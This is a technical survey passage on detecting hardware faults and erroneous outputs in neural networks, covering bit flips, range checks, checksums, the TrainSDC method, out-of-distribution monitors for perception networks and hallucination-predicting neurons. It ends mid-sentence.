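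A model has too many components for each to have its own carefully tuned alarm, but Rushing and Nanda describe importance as heavily concentrated in a few of them. Massive activations are an extreme case, and they are easy to monitor. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141, so a drop to zero would be a change of 18 standard deviations. In LLaMA2-13B, it would be 88 standard deviations. The first token's activations can't depend on later tokens, so if every prompt begins with the same token, their correct values are the same every time apart from rounding, and the alarm can have a very narrow range.

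The operator has to choose carefully which token position to monitor. In LLaMA2-7B, two of the four massive activations appear only if the text contains a full stop or a line break, so an alarm that always expects four would go off on harmless prompts. The two on the first token are safer to monitor. They last from layer 2 to about layer 30, so a check near layer 30 can also detect damage in the layers between. An alarm on any activation above 100 would be useless, because it would go off on every prompt.

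Such a monitor would detect a bit flip that disabled the super weight, or a fault in the layer that creates the massive activations, but it would miss most faults elsewhere in the model. It would also be nearly useless for detecting behavioural failures, because the monitored value stays almost the same whether the answer is right or wrong. The core neurons in the true-or-false experiments look more promising, since their activations differ between true and false statements. However, Ahmad and colleagues kept only statements that the models judged correctly, so their results don't show whether these neurons could be used to predict a model's errors.

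## Hardware faults in large language models

A language model does billions of calculations for every token, and any of them can be affected by silent data corruption, a hardware error that the chip doesn't report. Some faults happen once, for example when radiation flips a bit. Others recur because the chip has aged or has a manufacturing defect, and these may appear only when the chip is hot or busy. Memory usually has error-correcting codes, but these don't protect arithmetic, as Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*.

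It is hard to say how common such errors are. *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos et al., 2025) cites reports that about 1 in 1,000 processors in large data centres is defective, but notes that no public data show how often these chips corrupt a program. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar et al., 2026) reports that Meta blamed silent data corruption for six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, and that Google estimated one corruption event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's figure covers only errors that someone noticed.

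### What one flipped bit does

Language models often calculate in bfloat16, a format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The exponent bits store the power of two plus 127. The number 0.75 is 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to the stored exponent and turns the number into 1.5 × 2¹²⁷, or about 2.6 × 10³⁸. Flipping the lowest fraction bit adds only 1/128 to the 1.5, which gives about 0.754.

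| Bit flipped in 0.75 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.75 |
| Top exponent bit | 2.6 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.754 |

Suppose a unit's activation normally lies between −10 and 10, and a range check raises an alarm on anything outside those limits. The check catches the flip in the top exponent bit but misses the flips in the other 15 bits.

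*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for exponent bits, numbered from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest). Flipping bit $j$ multiplies the value by $2^{2^j}$ if the bit is 0 and divides it by the same amount if the bit is 1. For any value between 1/128 and 1, bits 3 to 6 are all 1 and bit 7 is 0, so a flip can enlarge the value either by a factor of at most 16 or by a factor of 2¹²⁸. The choice of limit for a range check therefore hardly matters for these values.

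If a unit's value is 2 or more, the top exponent bit is already 1, so flipping it makes the value almost zero. The unit then looks dead or inactive, and a range check does not detect the fault.

Experiments confirm that larger errors are more likely to change a model's output. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in a GPU's registers while it ran six small language models. One flip turned 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷ and changed the model's output. Flipping the top exponent bit silently changed the output in 23–24% of runs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, whereas flipping a low-order bit did so in under 1%.

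Some errors involve no abnormal value. Chai and colleagues traced 200 silent corruptions to their causes and found that 11% came from damaged memory addresses. In one case, the program calculated the right number but stored it in the wrong place, so a range check on that number would not have caught the error.

### Range checks and activation distributions

A range check compares one activation with two limits, so it takes very little compute. It works best when each unit has its own limits. In LLaMA2-7B, a single limit for a whole layer would have to allow massive activations of around 2,500, although a typical activation is about 0.2. That limit would still catch an activation of 2.6 × 10³⁸, but it would miss a unit that jumped from 0.2 to 200.

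A value can also be normal for a layer but unusual for a particular unit. Suppose a unit always outputs between 4 and 5, while other units in its layer range from −10 to 10. If a fault changes the unit's output to 0, comparing it with the unit's past values reveals the error, but comparing it with the layer's limits does not.

Jiao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Data Corruptions in AI Systems*, describe a monitor that uses such records. They call it Dr. DNA, for "distribution of neuron activations", and presented it at the ASPLOS conference in 2024. Before deployment, it picks random units in each layer and records a histogram of each one's activations on normal inputs. It also records a histogram for the layer and the layer's highest and lowest values. On each new input, it adds up three scores:

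- whether the activations go outside the layer's normal range;
- how far their overall distribution has moved from the layer's usual histogram;
- how unusual each sampled activation is for its own unit.

If the total is well above its normal level, the system stops the calculation and reports an error.

The team compared detectors on ten vision models.

| Detector | Faults detected | False positives |
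|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest values only | 73% | 7% |
| Layer's overall distribution, without unit histograms | 16% | 38% |
| Dr. DNA | 95% on average | 3% |

The simplified detector in the middle row did much worse than a plain range check, even though it used more values. A layer-wide histogram doesn't show which unit produced which value, and one wrong value among thousands barely changes its shape. Adding the single-unit histograms improved detection. A population monitor can therefore lose the information that reveals a fault in one unit, and Dr. DNA works partly because it includes many single-unit monitors. Its delay was under 2.5%. These figures may not apply to language models, whose activations are far more uneven.

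### Norm bounds

So far the limits have come from past activations. A detector can instead calculate a limit from the numbers that went into the current activation. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, $C = AB$. Each row of $A$ holds the inputs for one token, each column of $B$ holds the weights of one unit, and $C_{ij}$ is the sum that unit $j$ computes for token $i$. For example,

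$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\3&5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}8&10\\18&20\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of each entry to the length of its row in $A$ times the length of its column in $B$:

$$|C_{ij}| \le \lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert.$$

The entry 20 is the dot product of the row (3, 4) and the column (0, 5). Both have length 5, so the entry can't exceed 25. The check catches a fault that changes the entry to 40 but misses one that changes it to 21.

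The limit is usually much looser than this. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers are nearly at right angles, for the same reason that unrelated hypervectors are. Their dot product is typically 1/64 of the limit, so an ordinary output could grow to about 64 times its size before this check detected an error.

Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) compared norm bounds with a recent checksum method in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*. They flipped bits in the layer outputs of four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, changing between 1 and 256 values at a time. To save memory, they used one limit for each matrix, based on its longest row and column. The norm bounds still had 99% of the checksum method's detection capability, and neither method raised a false alarm on the fault-free runs.

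The format of the numbers may explain this. Many bit flips either change a value by a small factor or make it extremely large, so a loose limit catches much the same faults as a tighter one. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the checksum method's threshold was also loose.

Norm bounds did much worse on the router of Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, where they had 55% of the checksum's detection capability. The router calculates eight scores for each token and uses them to choose which sub-networks process it. A small error matters more in a router because it can change which score is highest and send the token to a different sub-network.

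### Checksums

A checksum tests whether the entries of a matrix product add up to the right total. To derive it, add up column $j$ of $C$ and change the order of the sums:

$$\sum_i C_{ij}=\sum_i\sum_k A_{ik}B_{kj}=\sum_k\Big(\sum_i A_{ik}\Big)B_{kj}.$$

The right-hand side depends only on $B$ and the column sums of $A$, so the hardware can calculate it without using $C$. In the example, the columns of $A$ add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying (4, 6) by $B$ gives (26, 30), which matches the column sums of $C$.

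Suppose a fault changes the 20 to 21. The second column of $C$ then adds up to 31 instead of 30, so the check fails. A similar check on the rows locates the error. The rows of $B$ add up to 2 and 8, and multiplying $A$ by these sums gives the expected row totals for $C$, 18 and 38, but the second row now adds up to 39. The fault is therefore in the second row and second column, and subtracting 1 repairs it. The arithmetic codes that Demidenko and Piuri built into each neuron use a related idea, but here a single check covers many units.

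A checksum can reveal one faulty unit even though it adds up many values, because it compares the sum with a prediction for the same input. The normal variation between inputs appears in both and cancels out, leaving only the fault and some rounding error. When 1,000 hypervector units were summed without such a prediction, the noise of 999 units hid a large shift in the other one.

### Rounding error

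In exact arithmetic, any mismatch would prove that something had gone wrong. But computers round their results, so even a fault-free calculation produces small mismatches, and the check needs a threshold.

Suppose a column contains 1,000 outputs of about 0.75, which the hardware rounds to bfloat16 before adding them precisely. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers in this range are about 0.004 apart. The rounding errors partly cancel, but their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.036. Changing one output from 0.75 to 0.754 shifts the sum by only a ninth of that. A threshold high enough to ignore rounding errors would miss this change, but would easily catch a change from 0.75 to 1.5. The checksum can therefore detect much smaller errors than the range check, but it misses the smallest ones.

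It also works only for linear operations. Attention includes a nonlinear step, softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each attention head uses these weights to average a set of value vectors. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) presents a single checksum for the whole attention operation. The method sums the entries of each value vector, averages those sums with the same weights, and compares the result with the sum of the output.

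With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the value vectors (1, 3) and (5, 1) give the output (2, 2.5), which adds up to 4.5. The check compares this with the weighted average of the value vectors' own sums, 4 and 6, which is also 4.5. If a fault changes both weights to 0.5, the output becomes (3, 2). Its sum and the weighted average are then both 5, so the check doesn't detect that the output is wrong.

Titopoulos and colleagues report detecting 97–99% of single bit flips in simulated hardware, using under 2% more energy. This detection rate is puzzling because some of the faults hit the stored queries, which affect only the attention weights. They may have compared the check with the sum from a fault-free run, which a working system wouldn't have. Between 0.6% and 2.7% of the injected faults hit the checking circuit and caused false alarms.

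### Faults that don't change the output

Most faults do no visible harm. When Chai and colleagues flipped one random bit during a run, an average of 78% of runs gave exactly the same output. The others crashed or produced different text. With eight flips, only 14% of runs were unaffected.

Whether a detector should react to a harmless fault depends on the cause. Repeating the calculation wastes time if a stray particle flipped a bit once, but an alarm is useful if the chip is defective, because a later error may matter more. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that a defective chip may also affect many calculations, so checking only some layers could be enough to find it.

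The opposite problem is a small error that passes every check and still changes the text. In the comparison of norm bounds and checksums, some flips in low-order fraction bits did this, though the changed text was not necessarily worse, since the team counted any difference in the tokens. One reason is that a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and reuses them, so a wrong stored value can affect every later token. Later checks don't detect the error because they confirm only that the model multiplied the stored numbers correctly. When the team made the model recalculate the keys and values each time, fewer faults changed the text.

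Checks also have to be fast enough to run all the time. On a cluster of 10,000 chips, a 10% slowdown loses the work of about 900 chips. The checksums slowed the models by about 6–13%, while norm bounds slowed them by less than 5%, and by almost nothing on the larger models tested. The gap between the two methods nearly disappeared at the largest batch size, probably because the extra row of sums is a smaller share of the work when $A$ has many rows.

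### Training that looks normal

Errors in training can last longer than errors in a single answer. Each training step has a forward pass, which calculates the model's output and its loss (a measure of error), and a backward pass, which calculates the gradients used to adjust the weights. If a fault corrupts a gradient, the resulting error in the weights carries over into the next step.

To make their faults realistic, Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 chip and recorded the resulting errors. They then introduced the same error patterns into 7,664 training runs of two small GPT-2 models, with one of the 16 GPUs faulty. Depending on the setup, 57–76% of the runs finished with a perplexity within 1% of normal.

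Some of the other runs had obvious spikes in the loss, and either recovered or got steadily worse. In others, the loss settled at a slightly higher level without any spike. The hardest cases to notice were those that Tyagi and colleagues call gradual drift, in which the loss curve looked the same as in a fault-free run while the weights moved away from that run's weights. They measured this distance as the length of the difference between the two sets of weights, and it kept growing when faults occurred in at least 1% of steps.

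A tiny disturbance can lead training to a different solution that is just as good, so different weights are not necessarily worse. But models with gradual drift scored lower on two language tests, despite their normal perplexity. These scores are better evidence of harm than the difference in weights, although Tyagi and colleagues ran the tests only on the larger model and in one number format.

The usual safeguard in training checks whether the loss has become infinite or "not a number", and skips the step if it has. This check has prevented many crashes, but it can't detect gradual drift in the weights, because every number involved remains finite. Comparing the weights with those from a fault-free run would detect the drift, but requires training the model a second time.

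Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao also found that faults often change a model's final weights without visibly affecting the loss. They flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training a model with 60 million parameters. Only flips in exponent bits measurably raised the loss, but faults in every multiplication routine they tested changed the final weights.

Faults in the backward pass did the most damage, and gradient clipping, a common safeguard, can make them worse. Clipping shrinks all the gradients when their combined size exceeds a limit, by multiplying them by the limit divided by that size. If one fault makes the size infinite, the multiplier is zero and all the gradients for that step are lost. In a run spread over thousands of chips, one faulty chip could waste the work all of them did in that step.

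Altenbernd and colleagues therefore monitor the typical size of the weight updates. When it jumps, especially if the gradients have jumped too, they repeat the step. In a test on the 60-million-parameter model, faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and repeating the flagged steps brought it back to 3.50. The monitor added about 1% to the running time, and at the chosen setting it raised no false alarms in fault-free training. However, the team chose faults with strong effects for this test, and such a monitor could miss a gradual drift.

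### TrainSDC

Xia and colleagues designed TrainSDC, published in August 2026, after measuring which faults leave lasting damage. In attention, the model compares a query vector with key vectors to get the scores for softmax. Faults in queries and keys barely disturbed the loss when they happened, but left some of the largest deviations at the end of training. Softmax helps hide these faults because its weights always lie between 0 and 1, however wrong the scores are. Faults in value vectors and feed-forward layers had larger immediate effects that faded.

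TrainSDC therefore uses different checks for different parts of the calculation. It calculates the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. For other faults in the forward pass, it measures how much attention and feed-forward layers change the overall size of the residual stream. Every GPU has the same weights, so this change should be similar on all of them. TrainSDC raises an alarm if the change on one GPU differs too much from the median of the others. If either check raises an alarm, it repeats the step before updating the weights.

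TrainSDC has no alarm for the backward pass. It instead multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵, which makes all the gradients 2¹⁵ times larger, then divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before updating the weights. This scaling changes which exponent bits are 0. For example, exponent bit 4 of a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ is 0, so flipping it multiplies the gradient by 65,536. After scaling, the bit is 1, so flipping it divides the gradient by 65,536. A gradient that is too small usually does much less damage than one that is too large.

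Xia and colleagues tested the system on Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, which they trained from random weights on six GPUs. Each fault flipped four bits in each of 10, 1,000 or 100,000 elements of a layer's output or gradient. The table gives the recall, or share of faults that set off an alarm, for the forward pass.

| Corrupted elements | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
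| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

The repeated calculation caught every fault in the queries and keys, regardless of size. The check on the residual stream was much better at catching large faults than small ones. In a separate test on Llama, it caught 35% of faults that corrupted 10 elements and 85% of those that corrupted 100,000.

Averaging over the whole residual stream dilutes a fault in a few units, as a rough calculation shows. In this setup, Llama's residual stream contains about two million numbers per GPU. Suppose they are all about the same size, and an alarm requires their overall size to rise by 1%, roughly the level the team used in several layers. A fault that enlarges only 10 of them must make each about 65 times larger to trigger the alarm, while one that enlarges 100,000 needs to increase each by only about 20%. A check on individual units would therefore be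 a useful addition.

Larger faults weren't always easier to detect. Across the two models, the system missed 45 faults in the attention weights at each of the three fault sizes. These weights come after the queries and keys, so the repeated calculation doesn't cover them, and their effect on the magnitude of the residual stream may be small. In the normalisation step before attention, the system missed 48 faults that affected 10 elements, but none of the larger ones.

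TrainSDC missed over half of the smallest faults, but the misses did surprisingly little harm. Without protection, faults that corrupted 10 elements raised perplexity by 4.0 on Llama and 5.4 on Qwen, whereas with TrainSDC the change was negligible. Most of this benefit came from scaling the gradients, which does not detect faults. Scaling alone reduced the increases to 0.07 and 0.25. With 100,000 corrupted elements, training failed under scaling alone, but the complete system kept the increase to about 0.17 on both models. It slowed training by 1.7% on Llama and 6.8% on Qwen.

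In 1,628 fault-free steps, 814 on each model, TrainSDC raised one false alarm, on Llama. With only one false alarm, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. At ten seconds a step, a week of training has about 60,000 steps, so this rate would produce about 37 false alarms a week. If real corruption occurs every week or two, as Google estimated for Gemini, nearly all alarms would be false. That would be a serious problem if each one stopped the run for an investigation, but repeating 37 steps out of 60,000 would add almost no time.

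## Perception networks with a range check on every unit

Range checks can also detect inputs unlike anything in the training data, even when the network's hardware works perfectly. Perception networks, which interpret images and other sensor data, need this warning because a classifier normally assigns every input to one of the classes it was trained on. A network trained on handwritten digits will output a digit even if the picture shows a shoe.

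A network's own confidence is not a reliable sign that its answer is right. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, tested a digit classifier on 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, it gave some digit a probability of at least 95%. A monitor has no correct answers to compare against while the system is running, but it can check whether the units are behaving as they did in training.

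### On/off patterns

Cheng and colleagues describe a 2018 monitor that records which units in a layer are on. It runs every training input through the network, writes 1 for each unit with an activation above 0 and 0 for the others, and stores the resulting patterns. At run time, it raises an alarm if a new input produces a pattern it hasn't stored.

Suppose training produced only the four patterns of the four-unit code from the first section: 1100, 0011, 1010 and 0101. The monitor accepts these and rejects the other 12 possible patterns. A check on each unit separately would accept all 16, because every unit is on in some of the four training patterns and off in others.

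This strictness causes false alarms in larger layers. Forty units have about a trillion possible patterns, and 60,000 training pictures can produce only a tiny fraction of them, so an ordinary picture may well produce a new one. The monitor can therefore accept patterns that differ from the nearest stored pattern in a few units. With a tolerance of one unit, the four-unit monitor accepts 12 patterns and rejects only 0000, 1111, 1001 and 0110.

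Storing the patterns can also be difficult. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) built this kind of monitor for a layer of 40 units but ran out of memory on a layer of 84. According to Cheng and colleagues, a later version avoids the problem by keeping the patterns in plain arrays and comparing them in parallel on a GPU. Neither version records how strongly a unit responds, so a unit whose response jumps from 2 to 200 still counts as on.

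### Minimum and maximum values

A range monitor, also called a box monitor, records the lowest and highest activation of each unit over the training inputs and may add a small margin at both ends. It raises an alarm if any unit leaves its range. Henzinger and colleagues recorded separate ranges for each class, using only correctly classified training inputs. At run time, their monitor uses the ranges for the class the network predicts. It can therefore raise an alarm when the network classifies a picture as a 7 but the units behave as they usually do for a 1, even though every activation is normal for some digit.

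A simple argument shows how often a normal input should fall outside a unit's range. Take $n$ training values and one new value from the same source. Each of the $n+1$ values is equally likely to be the highest, so the new one exceeds all the others with probability $1/(n+1)$. The same holds for the lowest, which gives a total of

$$\frac{2}{n+1}.$$

With 1,999 training inputs, an average of 0.1% of normal values fall outside the range. MNIST has about 6,000 training pictures per digit, which gives about 0.03%. The true rate may be higher, since a network usually fits its training pictures more closely than new ones.

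Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitor on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. They trained each network on some of the classes and used the others as unfamiliar inputs. The traffic signs had fewer than 1,000 training pictures per class, too few for reliable ranges, so the team widened the ranges by 10%. On MNIST, with five familiar and five unfamiliar digits, widening the ranges by 9% removed every false alarm. However, wider ranges also let more unfamiliar inputs go undetected.

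In another test, the team extended the ranges to also cover the familiar test pictures. This necessarily eliminated the false alarms, but often barely reduced the number of unfamiliar inputs detected. The false alarms therefore seem to have come mostly from too little data rather than from a close similarity between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

### Counting the units outside their ranges

Checking the range of every unit creates many chances for a false alarm. Suppose a layer has 500 independent units, each with a range that covers 99.9% of normal values. On a normal input, all 500 stay within their ranges with probability $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. At least one unit therefore raises a false alarm on about 39% of normal inputs.

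Cheng and colleagues describe a remedy that Hashemi and co-workers proposed in 2021: raising an alarm only when more than a set number of units are outside their ranges. On a normal input, an average of 0.5 units are outside their ranges, and higher counts quickly become rare.

| Units outside their ranges | Share of normal inputs that cause an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 39% |
| 2 or more | 9% |
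| 3 or more | 1.4% |
| 4 or more | 0.2% |

Suppose an unfamiliar input pushes each unit out of its range with a probability of 2%. A monitor on one unit would detect only 2% of such inputs. But on average ten of the 500 units would be out of range, so an alarm that triggers when at least four are out of range would detect 99% of these inputs. It would still miss an input that pushes only three units out of range, however extreme their activations are.

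Correlation between units changes these figures greatly. Suppose the 500 units form 50 independent groups of ten, and the units in a group always leave their ranges together. The average number of units out of range is still 0.5, but whenever one unit is out of range, at least nine others are too. An alarm triggered by one or more violations goes off on 4.9% of normal inputs instead of 39%. An alarm triggered by four or more also goes off on 4.9%, nearly 30 times its previous rate. Raising the limit to 11 violations, which requires at least two groups, lowers the rate to 0.1%. Since real units are correlated in more complicated ways, an engineer should set the limit by counting violations on normal inputs that were not used to set the ranges.

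Hashemi and co-workers also defined the ranges differently, as each unit's average plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation. Three standard deviations cover 99.7% of values if the activations follow a bell curve. Cheng and colleagues caution against assuming this and recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. But it guarantees only 89% coverage at three standard deviations, and guaranteeing 99.9% would require about 32, a range so wide that the check would miss most unfamiliar inputs.

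### Normal values in an abnormal combination

Counting range violations can't detect an input that keeps every unit within its range but produces an unusual combination of values. Suppose two units each have an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Activations of 2 and −2 are ordinary for each unit alone. But the difference between the two units has a standard deviation of 0.45, and here it is 4, about nine standard deviations from its average.

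The Mahalanobis distance detects such combinations. For a list of activations $x$, it is

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ contains the units' averages and $\Sigma$ their variances and covariances. Activations of 2 and 2 have a distance of about 2, while activations of 2 and −2 have a distance of about 9. The price is that a layer of 500 units has 125,250 different variances and covariances to estimate, compared with 1,000 limits for a range check.

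Henzinger and colleagues tried a partial remedy, adding limits on combinations of each pair of units. On MNIST, range checks on four layers detected more unfamiliar inputs than these pairwise limits did on one layer, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. However, the range checks covered three more layers, so the result doesn't show that relationships between units are unimportant.

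*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 monitors on one fully connected MNIST network, including Hashemi's monitor, which checks each unit separately, and one based on the Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the AUROC of these two monitors for five kinds of abnormal input. The middle column shows what the per-unit monitor would have scored if its high and low outputs had swapped meanings.

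| Abnormal input | Per-unit monitor | Per-unit monitor, reversed | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise added | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Contrast increased | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Colours inverted | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Picture rotated | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Japanese characters | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

An AUROC of 0 on inverted pictures means the monitor separated them from normal digits perfectly but in the wrong direction. This may be a sign error in the software, since two other distance-based monitors also scored 0. As published, the per-unit monitor is worse than chance on all five kinds of input. Even with its scores reversed, it does worse than the Mahalanobis distance on three kinds, equally well on one and better on one. These results favour the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the whole layer, but one small digit network is weak evidence about larger perception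 systems.

Azeem and colleagues also tuned four monitors to detect CIFAR-10 photographs fed to a digit network while accepting at least 70% of normal digits. The per-unit monitor detected more of the photographs than the other three, which included a box monitor. But it also raised false alarms on about 30% of normal digits, more than any of the others. Its higher detection rate doesn't show that it was the better monitor, because the tuning had made it more sensitive.

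### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A network can answer correctly on an unfamiliar input, and many wrong answers come from familiar inputs. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, note that an alarm based on a network's internal activations can mean either that the input is unfamiliar or that the network has misread a familiar one. They recommend judging such monitors by whether they detect wrong answers, and reserving the term "out-of-distribution monitor" for monitors that examine only the input.

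Their own design, for a network that finds runways in images taken during landing, uses three monitors in sequence. The first checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the system's design limits. The second compares the image's brightness, colour saturation and other simple properties with those of the training images. The third, a box monitor, runs after the network and checks whether values in the layer just before the output fall within ranges recorded only from correct detections. The first monitor can't detect fog, for instance, because fog doesn't change the aircraft's position, so one of the others must.

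Dario and colleagues evaluate each monitor by the shares of dangerous images it rejects and lets through, and by the share of safe images it rejects. An image counts as dangerous if the network misses the runway, locates it too inaccurately or reports one that isn't there. Rejecting a strange image that the network handles correctly therefore counts against the monitor.

An experiment with pairs of units shows how much the two goals can differ. In *Node co-activations as a means of error detection*, Myllyaho, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2022) trained four networks on Fashion-MNIST, leaving out one class each time. They then looked for rare co-activations, in which two units are on together although one was on for under 5% of the training inputs that activated the other. These are the results for a convolutional network trained without ankle boots.

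| Test pictures | Number | Average rare co-activations | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar class, right answer | 8,265 | 39,026 | 9,380 |
| Familiar class, wrong answer | 735 | 40,490 | 13,811 |
| Ankle boots | 1,000 | 115,803 | 85,318 |

Ankle boots produced about three times as many rare co-activations as the familiar classes. Wrong answers produced only 4% more than right ones, a difference that was statistically significant but too small to be much use for flagging individual errors. Even individual ankle boots would be hard to flag without false alarms, because the highest count of all, 739,477, came from a picture that the network classified correctly.

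Myllyaho and colleagues see more promise in monitoring the average count over many inputs to detect gradual changes in those inputs. Based on these figures, the average would rise by about 20% if one picture in ten were an ankle boot.

### Neurons that are active when tests fail

To detect wrong answers, a monitor could instead use the units that tend to be active when the network fails. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, adapted a method that programmers use to find bugs, which ranks lines of code by how often they run in failed tests and how rarely in passed ones. DeepFault treats each neuron like a line of code. It counts how often the neuron was active on inputs the network got right and on inputs it got wrong, then calculates a suspiciousness score. One of its three formulas, Tarantula, is

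$$\text{suspiciousness} = \frac{F}{F+P},$$

where $F$ is the share of failed tests on which the neuron was active and $P$ is the share of passed tests.

Suppose a network fails 100 of 1,000 tests, and a neuron is active on 80 of the failures and 180 of the 900 passes. Then $F$ is 0.8 and $P$ is 0.2, so the score is 0.8. A neuron that is always active scores 0.5. As a run-time alarm, the first neuron would detect 80% of failures, but 180 of its 260 alarms would be false. Ochiai, another of the formulas, accounts for false alarms. It multiplies the share of failures detected (0.8) by the share of alarms that are real (0.31) and takes the square root, which gives 0.50.

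A neuron can score high without being faulty. If a network often misclassifies cats, a neuron that correctly detects cats will be active on many failures. DeepFault reduces this problem by analysing each class separately, but a neuron that correctly detects blur could still score high if blurred cats are hard to recognise.

Eniser and colleagues tested the scores on three MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks. They took images that a network classified correctly and altered them slightly to make the most suspicious neurons more active, then did the same with randomly chosen neurons for comparison. The table shows the accuracy of one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network on the altered images when the researchers targeted ten neurons. D* is the third formula.

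| Neurons chosen by | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | 23% | 20% |
| Ochiai | 20% | 16% |
| D* | 23% | 90% |
| Random choice | 75% | 79% |

In all six networks, Tarantula and Ochiai were significantly better than random choice at finding neurons that could cause errors. D* was significantly better only on MNIST. D* mainly picked neurons in early layers of the CIFAR-10 network the team examined most closely, which may explain its poor results.

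Eniser and colleagues conclude that the suspicious neurons are insufficiently trained, but their experiment shows only that the network often misclassifies images altered to excite these neurons. The neurons might still help it classify ordinary images correctly. A run-time monitor would need a neuron's activity to predict errors on new, unaltered images, and the team didn't test this. They write that finding a single defective neuron "has limited value", because a network's decision combines the effects of many neurons.

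### Neuron coverage

Before deployment, developers can also use unit activity to judge how thoroughly they have tested a network. Programmers often measure which lines of a program their tests have run. Neuron coverage, the equivalent for networks, is the share of neurons that at least one test activates. Myllyaho and colleagues explain that if a neuron never activates during testing, its effect remains unknown. A tool called DeepXplore generates test inputs that increase coverage.

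High coverage is weak evidence of thorough testing in a distributed code. In the four-unit code, testing only "cat" (1100) and "dog" (0011) activates every unit, so coverage is 100% although nobody has tested "car" or "bus". If a larger network has 1,000 units, each active on a random half of inputs, ten tests leave only about one unit never activated on average. Further tests can then hardly raise coverage, however many errors they might find.

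Coverage also ignores which units are active together. The ankle boots in Myllyaho's experiment stood out because they activated unusual pairs of units, but ordinary tests could have activated each of those units separately. Because the original measure is coarse, developers have made finer ones. Eniser and colleagues cite DeepGauge, which measures coverage at several levels of detail.

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, especially if some units are selective. A set of test photographs without waterfalls might never activate a waterfall unit like the one in AlexNet. The developers could tell from the gap in coverage that they had left part of the network untested, even if the network had classified every photograph correctly.

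## Neurons that predict hallucination

Hallucinations, the plausible but false answers that language models sometimes give, are a typical behavioural failure. DeepFault linked some neurons in an image classifier to the classifier's failures but did not test whether those neurons could predict new errors. Between December 2025 and September 2026, several groups ran such tests on language models.

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether an answer is a hallucination. The paper calls these hallucination-associated neurons, or H-neurons. Later studies agree that a few neurons can give a useful warning, but dispute whether those particular neurons are special.

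### The contribution score

Gao and colleagues asked a model each question from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers, ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. They kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without declining to answer. They used GPT-4o to mark the words in each response that gave the answer, because a phrase such as "The answer is" can't be false.

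Next they measured how much each neuron contributed to the response. A neuron in a feed-forward layer has a fixed list of output weights. It multiplies this list by its activation and adds the result to the layer's output. The contribution score of neuron $j$ is the size of what it adds, divided by the size of the layer's whole output:

$$\text{contribution}_j = \frac{|z_j|\,\lVert w_j\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

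Here $z_j$ is the neuron's activation, $w_j$ is its vector of output weights and $h$ is the layer's output vector. For example, an activation of 2, an output weight vector of length 0.3 and a layer output of length 12 give a score of (2 × 0.3)/12 = 0.05.

An activation of −2 would give the same score, so the score doesn't show the direction of the contribution. The score also depends on the other neurons, which help determine the length of $h$. A neuron's score can rise just because the rest of the layer has become less active.

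### How an L1 penalty selects neurons

A classifier then learned to predict hallucination from these scores. It computes a weighted sum of the neurons' scores and turns it into a probability. The positive examples were scores from the answer words of false responses. The negative examples were scores from correct answers and from the surrounding words, so that the classifier would not pick neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact or writes a sentence.

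With hundreds of thousands of neurons and only 2,000 responses, a classifier could easily memorise the training data. Gao and colleagues therefore used an L1 penalty. During training, the classifier minimises

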